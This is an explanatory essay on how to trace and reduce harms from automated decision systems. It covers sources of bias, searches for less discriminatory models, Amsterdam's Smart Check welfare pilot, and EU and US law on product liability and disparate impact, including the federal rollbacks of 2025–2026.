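A hazard built into the rules of a process gets the highest likelihood rating, "systemic", so even a moderate impact produces a high risk. But if analysts consider a difference in treatment intentional and justified, they rate its impact as "none", and the method requires no change. The recruitment company's distance rule could therefore be rated a high risk or no risk at all, depending on whether the analysts accept the company's reasons for it. Broccia and colleagues require analysts to record these judgements, so others can at least challenge them.

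### Seven sources inside a model

When a trace leads back to a statistical model, the analyst still has to find out what went wrong in making it. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, list seven possibilities:

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflect an unjust world | Models trained on news and web pages link "nurse" with women |
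| Representation bias | The data contain too few examples of some people | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement bias | A proxy fits some groups worse than others | Arrests stand in for crimes, although police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | General language software mistakes local rap lyrics in Chicago teenagers' tweets for threats |
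| Learning bias | The training method widens gaps between groups | Making a model more compact reduces its accuracy most on rare cases |
| Evaluation bias | The test data don't resemble the users | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of test photographs |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not made for | Courts use a prediction of reoffending to set the length of a sentence |

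The distinctions matter because similar harms can need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records from more women, and the model improves. Her colleague has a model that rates too few women as suitable for a laboratory job, so he also adds data on more women, but his model doesn't improve. His data consist of ratings by people who underrate women, so he needs a better measure of suitability rather than more of the same ratings.

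Suresh and Guttag call all seven "bias" mainly because others do. Historical bias need not involve any deviation from a declared function, since a model can reproduce the world exactly as its makers promised. Their list is also about machine learning, so it is less useful for the rest of a decision process. It doesn't cover the clinic's decision to stop posting letters, and the distance rule, which developers wrote by hand, fits none of the seven very well.

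### From a possible path to a cause

An open path shows that a candidate's address can affect who gets the job, but not how much. The diagram would look the same whether the distance factor ranged from 0.99 to 1 or from 0.1 to 1.

Causal path analysis estimates the size of each effect. In its simplest form, the effect along a path is the product of the effects of its steps, and the total effect is the sum over all paths. Suppose candidates from a poorer suburb live 20 km further from employers on average, and each kilometre takes 0.3 points off a score. The distance path then lowers their average score by 20 × 0.3 = 6 points. If recruiters who distrust the suburb's schools take off another 2 points, the total gap is 8 points. Dropping the distance rule would remove three quarters of it.

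This calculation assumes that the analyst has drawn every relevant path and that no hidden factor distorts the estimates. It also assumes that each kilometre lowers every candidate's score by the same number of points, which is false for the company's tool because it multiplies scores by a factor. A factor of 0.8 takes 18 points from a candidate with 90 but only 10 from a candidate with 50. With software, it is easier to run the tool again with the factor set to 1 for everyone and compare the two lists. The company can't rerun a recruiter's judgement so easily, so a causal model may be the best option for human decisions.

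Measuring a causal path doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) describes counterfactual fairness, a strict standard, as requiring that no causal pathway lead from a sensitive attribute to the decision. When hiring an interpreter, a path from national origin to the decision seems legitimate if it runs through fluency, but usually not if it runs through postcode. Separating the two paths lets people debate each on its merits.

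Several decisions can also be necessary for the same harm. Suppose the distance rule moves a candidate from 12th place to 25th, and the recruiter calls only the first 20. Either dropping the rule or calling 25 people would have gotten the candidate a call, so it makes little sense to divide the harm into shares that add up to 100%. Changing one decision may not be enough to prevent the harm, though. If the client would have rejected this candidate anyway because of an accent, dropping the rule gets the candidate a phone call but no job.

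A network without loops has trouble representing effects that build up over time. If people who live far away never hear from the company, they may stop registering. Next year's database then contains fewer of them, and the rule appears to harm fewer people. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* that situations with identical statistics can call for very different judgements about fairness, and that telling them apart requires a causal or dynamic model. STPA includes feedback from the start, so a missing loop shows up as a finding.

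People also leave things out when they describe their work. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who lets friends through more easily. The official diagram shows these friends passing the selection meeting, but they took another route. The analyst can draw this route as an alternative, but only after suspecting that it exists.

Someone also has to decide where the trace ends. The distance factor leads back to the developers, who may have added it because clients want staff who live nearby. Candidates from poorer families live further away because of rents, and rents depend partly on decades of housing policy. STPA ends the trace at the limit of what the people or programs in the system can control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of builders who can fence the roof they are repairing but not the neighbour's.

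This is a sensible rule, but a company that sets its own boundary may include little beyond its software. The recruitment company cannot lower rents, but it can ask clients whether they need someone who lives nearby. It seems best to include every decision that anyone in the process could change, and to record conditions such as rents as constraints.

### Who can follow the trace

An outside researcher who can interview everyone is in a much better position to trace a harm than a rejected candidate. *Transparency as Answerability* returns to the municipality that was considering a chat-based recruitment tool, this time for senior jobs. Brännström and colleagues call a system transparent to a person in a given role if that person can use the parts of the network open to them to answer the questions someone in that role can legitimately ask. Answering a question about how the process works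 requires a description of its structure, while a question about one candidate requires records of what happened to that candidate, and a question about consistency requires records of many cases.

They assessed 24 questions from five roles, before the tool was introduced and under three ways of using it. The table shows a few of their judgements. The last column covers the case where the tool's output alone determines who reaches the interviews.

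| Role | Question | Before the tool | With the tool deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Was I hired, and if not, where did I drop out? | Answerable | Answerable |
| Recruiter | Did we treat candidates consistently and without discrimination? | Answerable | Not answerable for the people the tool rejects |
| HR manager | Which steps handle personal data? | Answerable | Not answerable |
| Appeals assessor | Did staff follow the official procedure? | Not answerable | Partly answerable |

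The HR manager no longer has an answer because the vendor outsourced human scoring without disclosing it. In the last row, by contrast, the tool makes selection easier to trace. It keeps some records, whereas the municipality's old selection meetings left little more than informal notes, so nobody could reconstruct them afterwards.

The method can also show who made a decision. If the tool only checks formal requirements, people assess everyone who meets them. If it ranks candidates for the selection meeting, people still decide, but they start from the tool's order and have not scored the candidates themselves. If it cuts the list by itself, tracing back from the rejected candidates leads through the tool's steps without reaching a human assessor at the municipality.

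Brännström and colleagues illustrate the limits of tracing a harm with an appeal. A candidate gives hostile answers to two early questions and scores zero on both, then gives very good answers that also score low. The appeals assessor knows that the software scores each answer separately, so the early answers should not have affected the later marks. A human scorer might have held the hostility against the candidate, but the assessor can't see whether a human did the scoring. The candidate knows what was said in the interview but not how it was scored, so even together they can't trace the cause of the low marks.

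After the assessment, the vendor had to disclose which candidates a human had scored, so an assessor could at least find out whom to ask.

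## Finding a less harmful design

A harm often results from a deliberate choice, such as the recruitment company's distance rule or the clinic's switch to texts. That alone doesn't make the choice a bad one, because almost any design leaves somebody worse off than another design would, and nobody has time to try them all.

### When a choice counts as unmitigated

Calling a design choice's risk of harm unmitigated implies that its makers could have reduced it. That is fair only if they could have foreseen the harm and a workable alternative existed with acceptable drawbacks.

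| Condition | The distance rule | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was foreseeable | Anyone with a map could see which districts would lose | People who know the subgroup, going by what the company could have known |
| A workable alternative existed | The tool could ignore distance for jobs that people do from home | Engineers, though outsiders can propose alternatives |
| The cost was acceptable | Clients might see a few more candidates who turn the job down because of the commute | The company together with the people who bear the harm |

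Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, imagine a firm that chooses arbitrarily between two models that look equally good on its data. Later records show that the other model would have treated groups more equally. They would judge the firm's past conduct only by the data it had before launch, because that data could not distinguish the models. But the firm should also use the later records when deciding which model to use from now on. So a harm that nobody could foresee at launch can become a choice not to reduce it, if someone sees the later figures and leaves the model running. Not having checked is a weaker excuse than having had no way to know, and the clinic could have counted the empty phone fields in its database in about a minute.

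An alternative also has to be one that people could have found. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that it makes little sense to call an algorithm necessary if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with less disparate effects. How much effort is reasonable probably depends on who is searching, since a small clinic can't train thousands of models as a bank can.

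The maker usually pays for a change, while the subgroup continues to be harmed without one, so they will disagree about what is too expensive. The clinic can easily work out the cost of 50 stamps. The harm from ten extra missed appointments is harder to estimate, and the patients and their doctors know more about it than the clinic's accountant does. The stamps are so clearly worth buying that it hardly matters who judges. It does matter for the distance rule, because some clients do lose staff to long commutes.

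### Two models with the same accuracy

Developers often have more alternatives than they expect. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) explains that many models can predict the same thing equally well but differ in how they work or which people they misjudge. Suppose an employer has two models for screening 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 280 men and 240 women are suitable for the job.

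| | Model A, men | Model A, women | Model B, men | Model B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 300 | 180 | 270 | 240 |
| Suitable and selected | 215 | 135 | 200 | 165 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 85 | 45 | 70 | 75 |
| Suitable but rejected | 65 | 105 | 80 | 75 |
| Mistakes | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Both models correctly classify 85% of the men and 85% of the women. But model A selects 30% of men and 18% of women, a ratio of 0.60, while model B selects 27% and 24%, a ratio of 0.89. Of model A's 150 mistakes about women, 105 are rejections of suitable candidates, compared with 75 for model B.

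The two models are equally accurate, but Model B selects 30 more people, 15 of them suitable and 15 not. This will hardly matter to an employer who only invites them to an interview, but it might matter to a lender, because 15 extra bad loans can lose more money than 15 extra good ones earn.

Model B also selects 15 fewer suitable men. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that trying to reduce a disparity this way needs no special legal justification, because nobody is entitled to have an employer choose one model over an equally accurate one. That seems right, but anyone a model rejects could still ask why, when in theory some equally accurate model would have accepted her.

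Such models exist because developers make many small choices, including which facts to use, which past cases to train on, what type of model to build and which random numbers to start from. The differences don't necessarily shrink as models improve. A perfect predictor would be unique, but real models are far from perfect, and the complex ones that fit the data best can also be the most sensitive to these choices. Black and colleagues mention a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points across three credit bureaus. If the bureaus had similar information and were equally good at predicting default, much of that spread probably came from arbitrary choices.

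A developer who chooses a model by accuracy alone therefore leaves its treatment of subgroups to chance. Black and colleagues recommend writing down what else the model must do, in what they call a meta-rule. A lender's meta-rule might require over 95% accuracy, the use of only recent banking data, and nearly equal approval rates for good payers in every group. The lender should also record how much time, money and data it had, so that a regulator or a rejected applicant can judge whether it tried hard enough to find such a model.

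The rule should state the result the lender wants, because removing a suspicious input from a model may not change its predictions. Black and colleagues cite an example in which two credit models made identical predictions, although one relied on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

### Searching for an alternative

The simplest search is to train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. Laufer and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of personal records, by training models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They varied only the random sample of training cases or the random numbers that training starts from. Out of 100 models, they kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates and compared it with the average of the 100 on fresh data. "Utility" here is a score that rewards correct selections and penalises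 wrong ones.

| Type of model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +1.2 points |
| Random forest | Random numbers | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |

These gains are small, but they require little more than computer time, and the random forest improved on both counts. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already small, the search produced no significant improvement. The model they kept was also often not the best of the 100 on fresh data. With random forests on the Adult data, it was the best only 30–37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing firms for considering and rejecting a model that later turns out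 to be fairer. A firm that expected such punishment would have a good reason not to look for fairer models.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, search more thoroughly. They look at linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant and approve everyone above a cut-off. Their program solves the problem

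minimise Δ(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | a candidate model |
| Δ | the largest gap between groups in the share of good payers whom the model rejects |
| FNR | the share of all good payers whom the model rejects |
| FPR | the share of all defaulters whom the model approves |
| FNR₀, FPR₀ | the same two rates for the lender's current model |
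| ε₁, ε₂ | how much worse the lender will let each rate become |

Model B above would fail this test if both allowances were zero, because it approves more unsuitable people than model A. If the program finds no better model, the lender has evidence that no linear model would pass, at least on those data.

Gillis and colleagues found a less discriminatory model in all 18 of their audits, which covered three datasets, two types of current model and three market conditions. In 15 audits, the gap between groups was also smaller on fresh data. In one set of credit records, the gap between people with little credit history and everyone else fell from 10.2 to 2.3 points.

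Their results are less favorable for the lender. In 15 of the 18 audits, the new model approved a larger share of defaulters on fresh data than the old one. For the credit records just mentioned, the share rose only from 11.6% to 12.6%, but in one audit of the small German dataset it rose from 34% to 62%. A lender would be unlikely to accept that increase. Gillis and colleagues say that finding such a model should prompt a lender to revisit its own, rather than adopt the new one as it is.

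They also warn that the answer depends on the measure, so a dishonest lender could pick a measure under which no better model exists. Their search also keeps the data and the predicted quantity fixed, so it would never have found the improvement that came from predicting illness instead of cost in the care-management algorithm.

Lenders vary widely in how they search for fairer models, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews with people who work in or around American fair lending programmes. Some firms build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest among those that lose no more than 1–2% in performance. One participant complained that regulators still offered "no concrete, crispy, guidance". But reducing inequality in outcomes can make matters worse if a lender's decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers are noisy and inaccurate, as Caro, Gillis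 and Nelson (2024) point out in *Modernizing Fair Lending*.

### Two excuses for not finding one

A company might say that mathematics forces it to choose between accuracy and equal treatment. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true. Let utility be the share of suitable people selected minus λ times the share of unsuitable people selected, where λ reflects how bad a wrong selection is. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a rule with equal selection rates and no loss of utility exists whenever the current model's utility is at most

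U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and b₁ and b₂ are the base rates. For the employer's 2,000 applicants, with λ = 1,

U* = 1 − (1,000/1,480) × (0.28 − 0.24) = 0.97

Model A's utility is 350/520 − 130/1,480, or about 0.59, which is far from the point where a trade-off becomes unavoidable. The employer therefore can't use an unavoidable trade-off as an excuse, but it still doesn't have a better model. The proof relies on knowing in advance who is suitable, and a rule that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from real data.

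The difficulty of the search is also a poor excuse. Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory model. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, but a firm may not need it. If critics must show a noticeable improvement before they can complain, they would have little basis for a complaint against a firm that has come close.

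Critics who have the records can also cheat by proposing a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the old data and every applicant in the new data. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it would be useless for future applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to work for people outside the existing data.

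### Design choices that affect groups unequally

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Sara Hooker criticises the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Some designs do more harm than others with the same data, and changing the design can be easier than collecting comprehensive new data.

Compression is one such choice. To make a model run on a phone, developers may delete the connections it uses least. Those connections may matter mainly for unusual cases, which would explain why compressed models lose the most accuracy on rare cases. If accuracy falls by 15 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up 5% of users and by 0.25 points for everyone else, overall accuracy falls by only about 1 point. A developer may think that loss is acceptable for a faster program.

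The two searches for fairer lending and income models give more recent evidence about the choice of model type. In the tests by Laufer and colleagues, random forests had the highest utility on both datasets but also the widest gaps between groups. But on the main credit records used by Gillis and colleagues, the random forest had a smaller gap on fresh data than logistic regression, at 4.1 points compared with 10.2. It also rejected 70% of good payers, compared with 51% for logistic regression, so its smaller gap is a weak reason to prefer it. The type of model clearly matters, but no type seems to be safest in every setting.

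### Changes outside the model

Every model in such a search produces a score that people use in the same way. Keeping the model and changing how people use its score can be cheaper and more effective.

Having a person review each flag protects people the model flagged wrongly, provided the reviewer has the time and information to disagree. It doesn't help people the model should have flagged but missed. Using the score differently can prevent more harm. For example, the clinic can phone patients who are likely to miss appointments instead of double-booking their slots.

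People the system misses need an alternative, as the 50 patients without phones needed letters. It also helps to let people report harm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a database where anyone can report a harm they believe a system did to them. An administrator searches the reports for subgroups that are harmed unusually often. If villagers are 10% of a clinic's patients but file 40% of the complaints, someone should find out why. However, the people who most need to report may not know they can, and a web form would miss the clinic's 50 patients again.

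Finally, an organisation can decide not to build the system. In their 2023 paper, Brännström and colleagues refer to "question zero", which is whether to use AI for a task at all. They point out that a system affects some people whatever its output, such as those whose private records it was trained on. Choosing a different model can't help these people if every candidate is trained on the same records.

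### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam tried many of these remedies on a single system. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. An investigation can delay payments. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

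In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city said it wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those investigated, using a model that avoided bias against vulnerable groups and outperformed caseworkers. The city had reason to be careful because the Dutch state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to profile risks. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

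Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. For fairness, the city decided that the same share of every group should be wrongly flagged, because it saw needless investigations as the main harm and wanted to spread them evenly. Other measures gave different pictures of the original model:

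| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch citizens worse by the last measure, but by the city's own measure it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. These figures come from a trial that had no consequences for applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals.

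The team then reweighted the training data. Among applicants who deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for applicants who did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link the model could learn between nationality and suspicion. The shares of wrong flags became almost equal for the two groups, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

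In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the new version. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was hardly any better at finding applications that should be flagged. The model was also biased in the opposite direction from before. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

Part of this happened because the model's threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers used to flag only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 120 of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 146 women. A model that treats men and women alike would produce a gap that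 large by chance about one time in twelve.

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the gap grew when the city corrected for nationality. The city ran these analyses itself, shared only totals to protect privacy, and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports more generally that the choice of subgroups can "make or break" a method for reducing bias. Amsterdam said that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. It might have thought to check, because a scorecard it once used for the same purpose counted parenthood as a risk factor. This omission comes closest to an unmitigated choice, although the correction for nationality held up so badly that a correction for parents might have failed too.

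The city also had employees review the model's flags before a decision was made. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for Smart Check, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third decided. If the first check worked, it kept some wrong flags from leading to investigations. But the team could not rule out that the model was discriminating, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

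### Objections to the purpose

Some people had opposed Smart Check long before its results came in. The Participation Council, which advises the city and includes welfare recipients and advocates, first heard about it in autumn 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They called it "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. If 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent and the city investigates 70, then at least 40 investigations find no fraud, however good the screening is. (Smart Check also looked for honest errors, so fraud alone understates what it could find.)

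Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the system's problems were unfixable. He argued that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also doubted that a city has the right to use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

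The council's objection would apply even if the pilot had gone perfectly. Smart Check would have performed its declared function, but the city would still have scored every applicant as a possible suspect, however fair the model was.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, replies that stopping was also a decision, because the city went back to caseworkers it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam has promised to study human bias in the process but has postponed the study several times. Berkers is right that ending the pilot did not end the harm. That is a good reason to correct the caseworkers' bias, but it does little to support using Smart Check, which was only slightly better than the caseworkers at finding the right applications and investigated more people.

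De Zwart asked why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, perhaps more about some groups than others, but anyone it wrongly flagged would only get a letter about a benefit they can't have.

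## Who is legally responsible when nothing malfunctioned

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check voluntarily. When an organisation keeps a harmful system running, the people it hurts may sue, and they don't have to claim that the system malfunctioned. Courts have for decades heard cases about products that injured people even though every part worked as the maker intended.

### Defects in the making and in the design

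Many American courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, no matter how careful the maker was. A ladder with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. If every ladder of a model tips over when someone leans sideways, and a slightly wider base would have prevented this, the model has a design defect.

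A manufacturing defect resembles a bias because both depart from what the maker planned. But a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked ladder rung, usually affects only a few units, whereas a bias is systematic. The clinic's program drops foreign numbers in every copy, so lawyers could argue about whether it has a manufacturing defect or a design defect. A design defect is close to an unmitigated design choice, since both depend on a foreseeable harm and a workable alternative.

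The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats a company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

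Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, fitness for use is not the test, so meeting the specification is not in itself a defence. Listing every conceivable side effect in the manual is not one either. Courts must also consider the specific needs of the product's intended users, which may help a subgroup of those users.

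A court can presume a defect from an obvious malfunction, but also from a breach of mandatory safety rules or a failure to disclose evidence. A court must also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The American and European tests can lead to different results for the tumour software, which would miss half as many of a subgroup's cases if it were trained on more scans. An American court would ask whether the better version was a reasonable alternative. Under the EU directive, a better product doesn't by itself make the first one defective, so the patients would have to argue that the public could expect fewer missed tumours. The manufacturer could still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of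 the time.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property and the loss of private data. Someone who falls ill after following a chatbot's diet advice might have a claim, but a court would have to decide whether the advice is part of the software or just information, which is not a product. A rejected job applicant has no claim under the directive, because discrimination and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew the proposal in February 2025, according to Law360. The applicant therefore has to rely on discrimination law.

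### Neutral rules with unequal effects

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which requires proof of intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that harm one group more than others. Thomsen illustrates the difference with two programs. One raises the predicted price of a house because the seller is male, so it treats men and women differently. The other predicts basketball skill from height, which applies the same rule to both but will tend to rate men higher.

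The disparate impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, and employees without diplomas were already doing the jobs well. The Supreme Court held that the company could not use such requirements unless they related to the work, even if it had not intended to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

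EU law calls its counterpart indirect discrimination. Suppose the recruitment company's distance rule keeps members of an ethnic minority off shortlists because many of them live far from employers. A case against the rule would go through these steps:

| Step | US disparate impact | EU indirect discrimination | The distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral practice | The claimant names a specific practice | The claimant names an apparently neutral rule or practice | Scores fall with distance |
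| Unequal effect | The claimant shows a significant statistical disparity that the practice causes | The claimant shows a particular disadvantage for people with a protected trait | Fewer minority candidates reach the shortlist |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and a business necessity | The employer shows a legitimate aim and a suitable means | Some clients lose staff to long commutes |
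| Alternative | The claimant shows a less discriminatory practice that the employer refuses to adopt | The employer shows that no milder means would do | Ignore distance for remote jobs |

None of the steps requires a bias. The last row matters most for software. In an American case, the claimant has to find the alternative, even though the company may be the only party with the data to train and test one. In a European case, the company has to show that its rule was necessary.

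For the second step, American agencies have long used a rule of thumb from their 1978 hiring guidelines. They generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The employer's two screening models are equally accurate, but the one that selects women at 60% of the men's rate fails this test, while the one that selects them at 89% passes.

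The EU's highest court addressed the last two steps in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district because of tampering, but at less than two metres elsewhere. The court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting safety were legitimate aims. Unless the practice was direct discrimination, the Bulgarian court had to check whether the company could have used less restrictive means and whether the burden on residents was disproportionate. A shopkeeper who was not Roma had brought the complaint, and the EU court let her rely on the law because she suffered the same disadvantage.

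Both systems protect only listed traits such as race, sex, disability and age, and only in some areas of life. The clinic's 50 patients without phones are a subgroup, but having no phone is not a protected trait. They would need to show that the switch to texts puts, say, disabled patients or an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. If they are simply poor, they may have suffered a harm that discrimination law does not cover.

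### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in McGuireWoods, 2025). In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact (Dorsey, 2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate-impact liability for lending in an April 2026 rule (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). Appel reported in August 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had also dropped it (*FTC pares back disparate impact*).

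Agencies that fund hospitals, schools and transport have also removed disparate impact from their rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Justice Department did so in December 2025 and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) in June. The education department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department also followed, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

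These changes leave a larger gap than the ones in employment. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so only the government could bring such cases, as the National Law Review explains. If a federally funded hospital used the care-management algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs, those patients would now need evidence under Title VI that the hospital meant to discriminate. The algorithm's accurate cost forecasts would be poor evidence of intent.

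The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026. In an opinion announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, its Office of Legal Counsel argued that the 1978 hiring guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, sets out the narrower test that the office proposed:

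- An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- The claimant must prove that this practice caused the disparity, and not some other practice or outside factor.
- Any alternative must serve the employer's purpose equally well.

On this reading, disparate impact covers only practices that suggest a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", which would remove most of the difference between it and disparate treatment. The office also presumes that aptitude tests are job-related, although Duke Power lost its case partly because it required them. A system that harms a subgroup through an ordinary business objective, with no sign of intent, would almost never violate the rule against disparate impact.

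The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out. Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies it binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* treats it as binding only on the EEOC, which asked for it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old guidance documents, and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. The agency also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the hiring guidelines themselves, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

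Employers who follow the opinion could still lose in court. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* explains that disparate impact remains a basis for private claims under Title VII and under state and local law, and that it can serve as evidence of intent. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She would judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. This is also a fair test of bias if the employer's declared function is to find people who can do the job.

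### A lawsuit against a software vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* may show how far the doctrine still applies to AI. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and none hired him. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

Workday does not hire people for its customers, so the federal court in California first had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it. The judge rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. An employer that delegates part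 of a hiring decision can therefore also pass on part of its legal responsibility.

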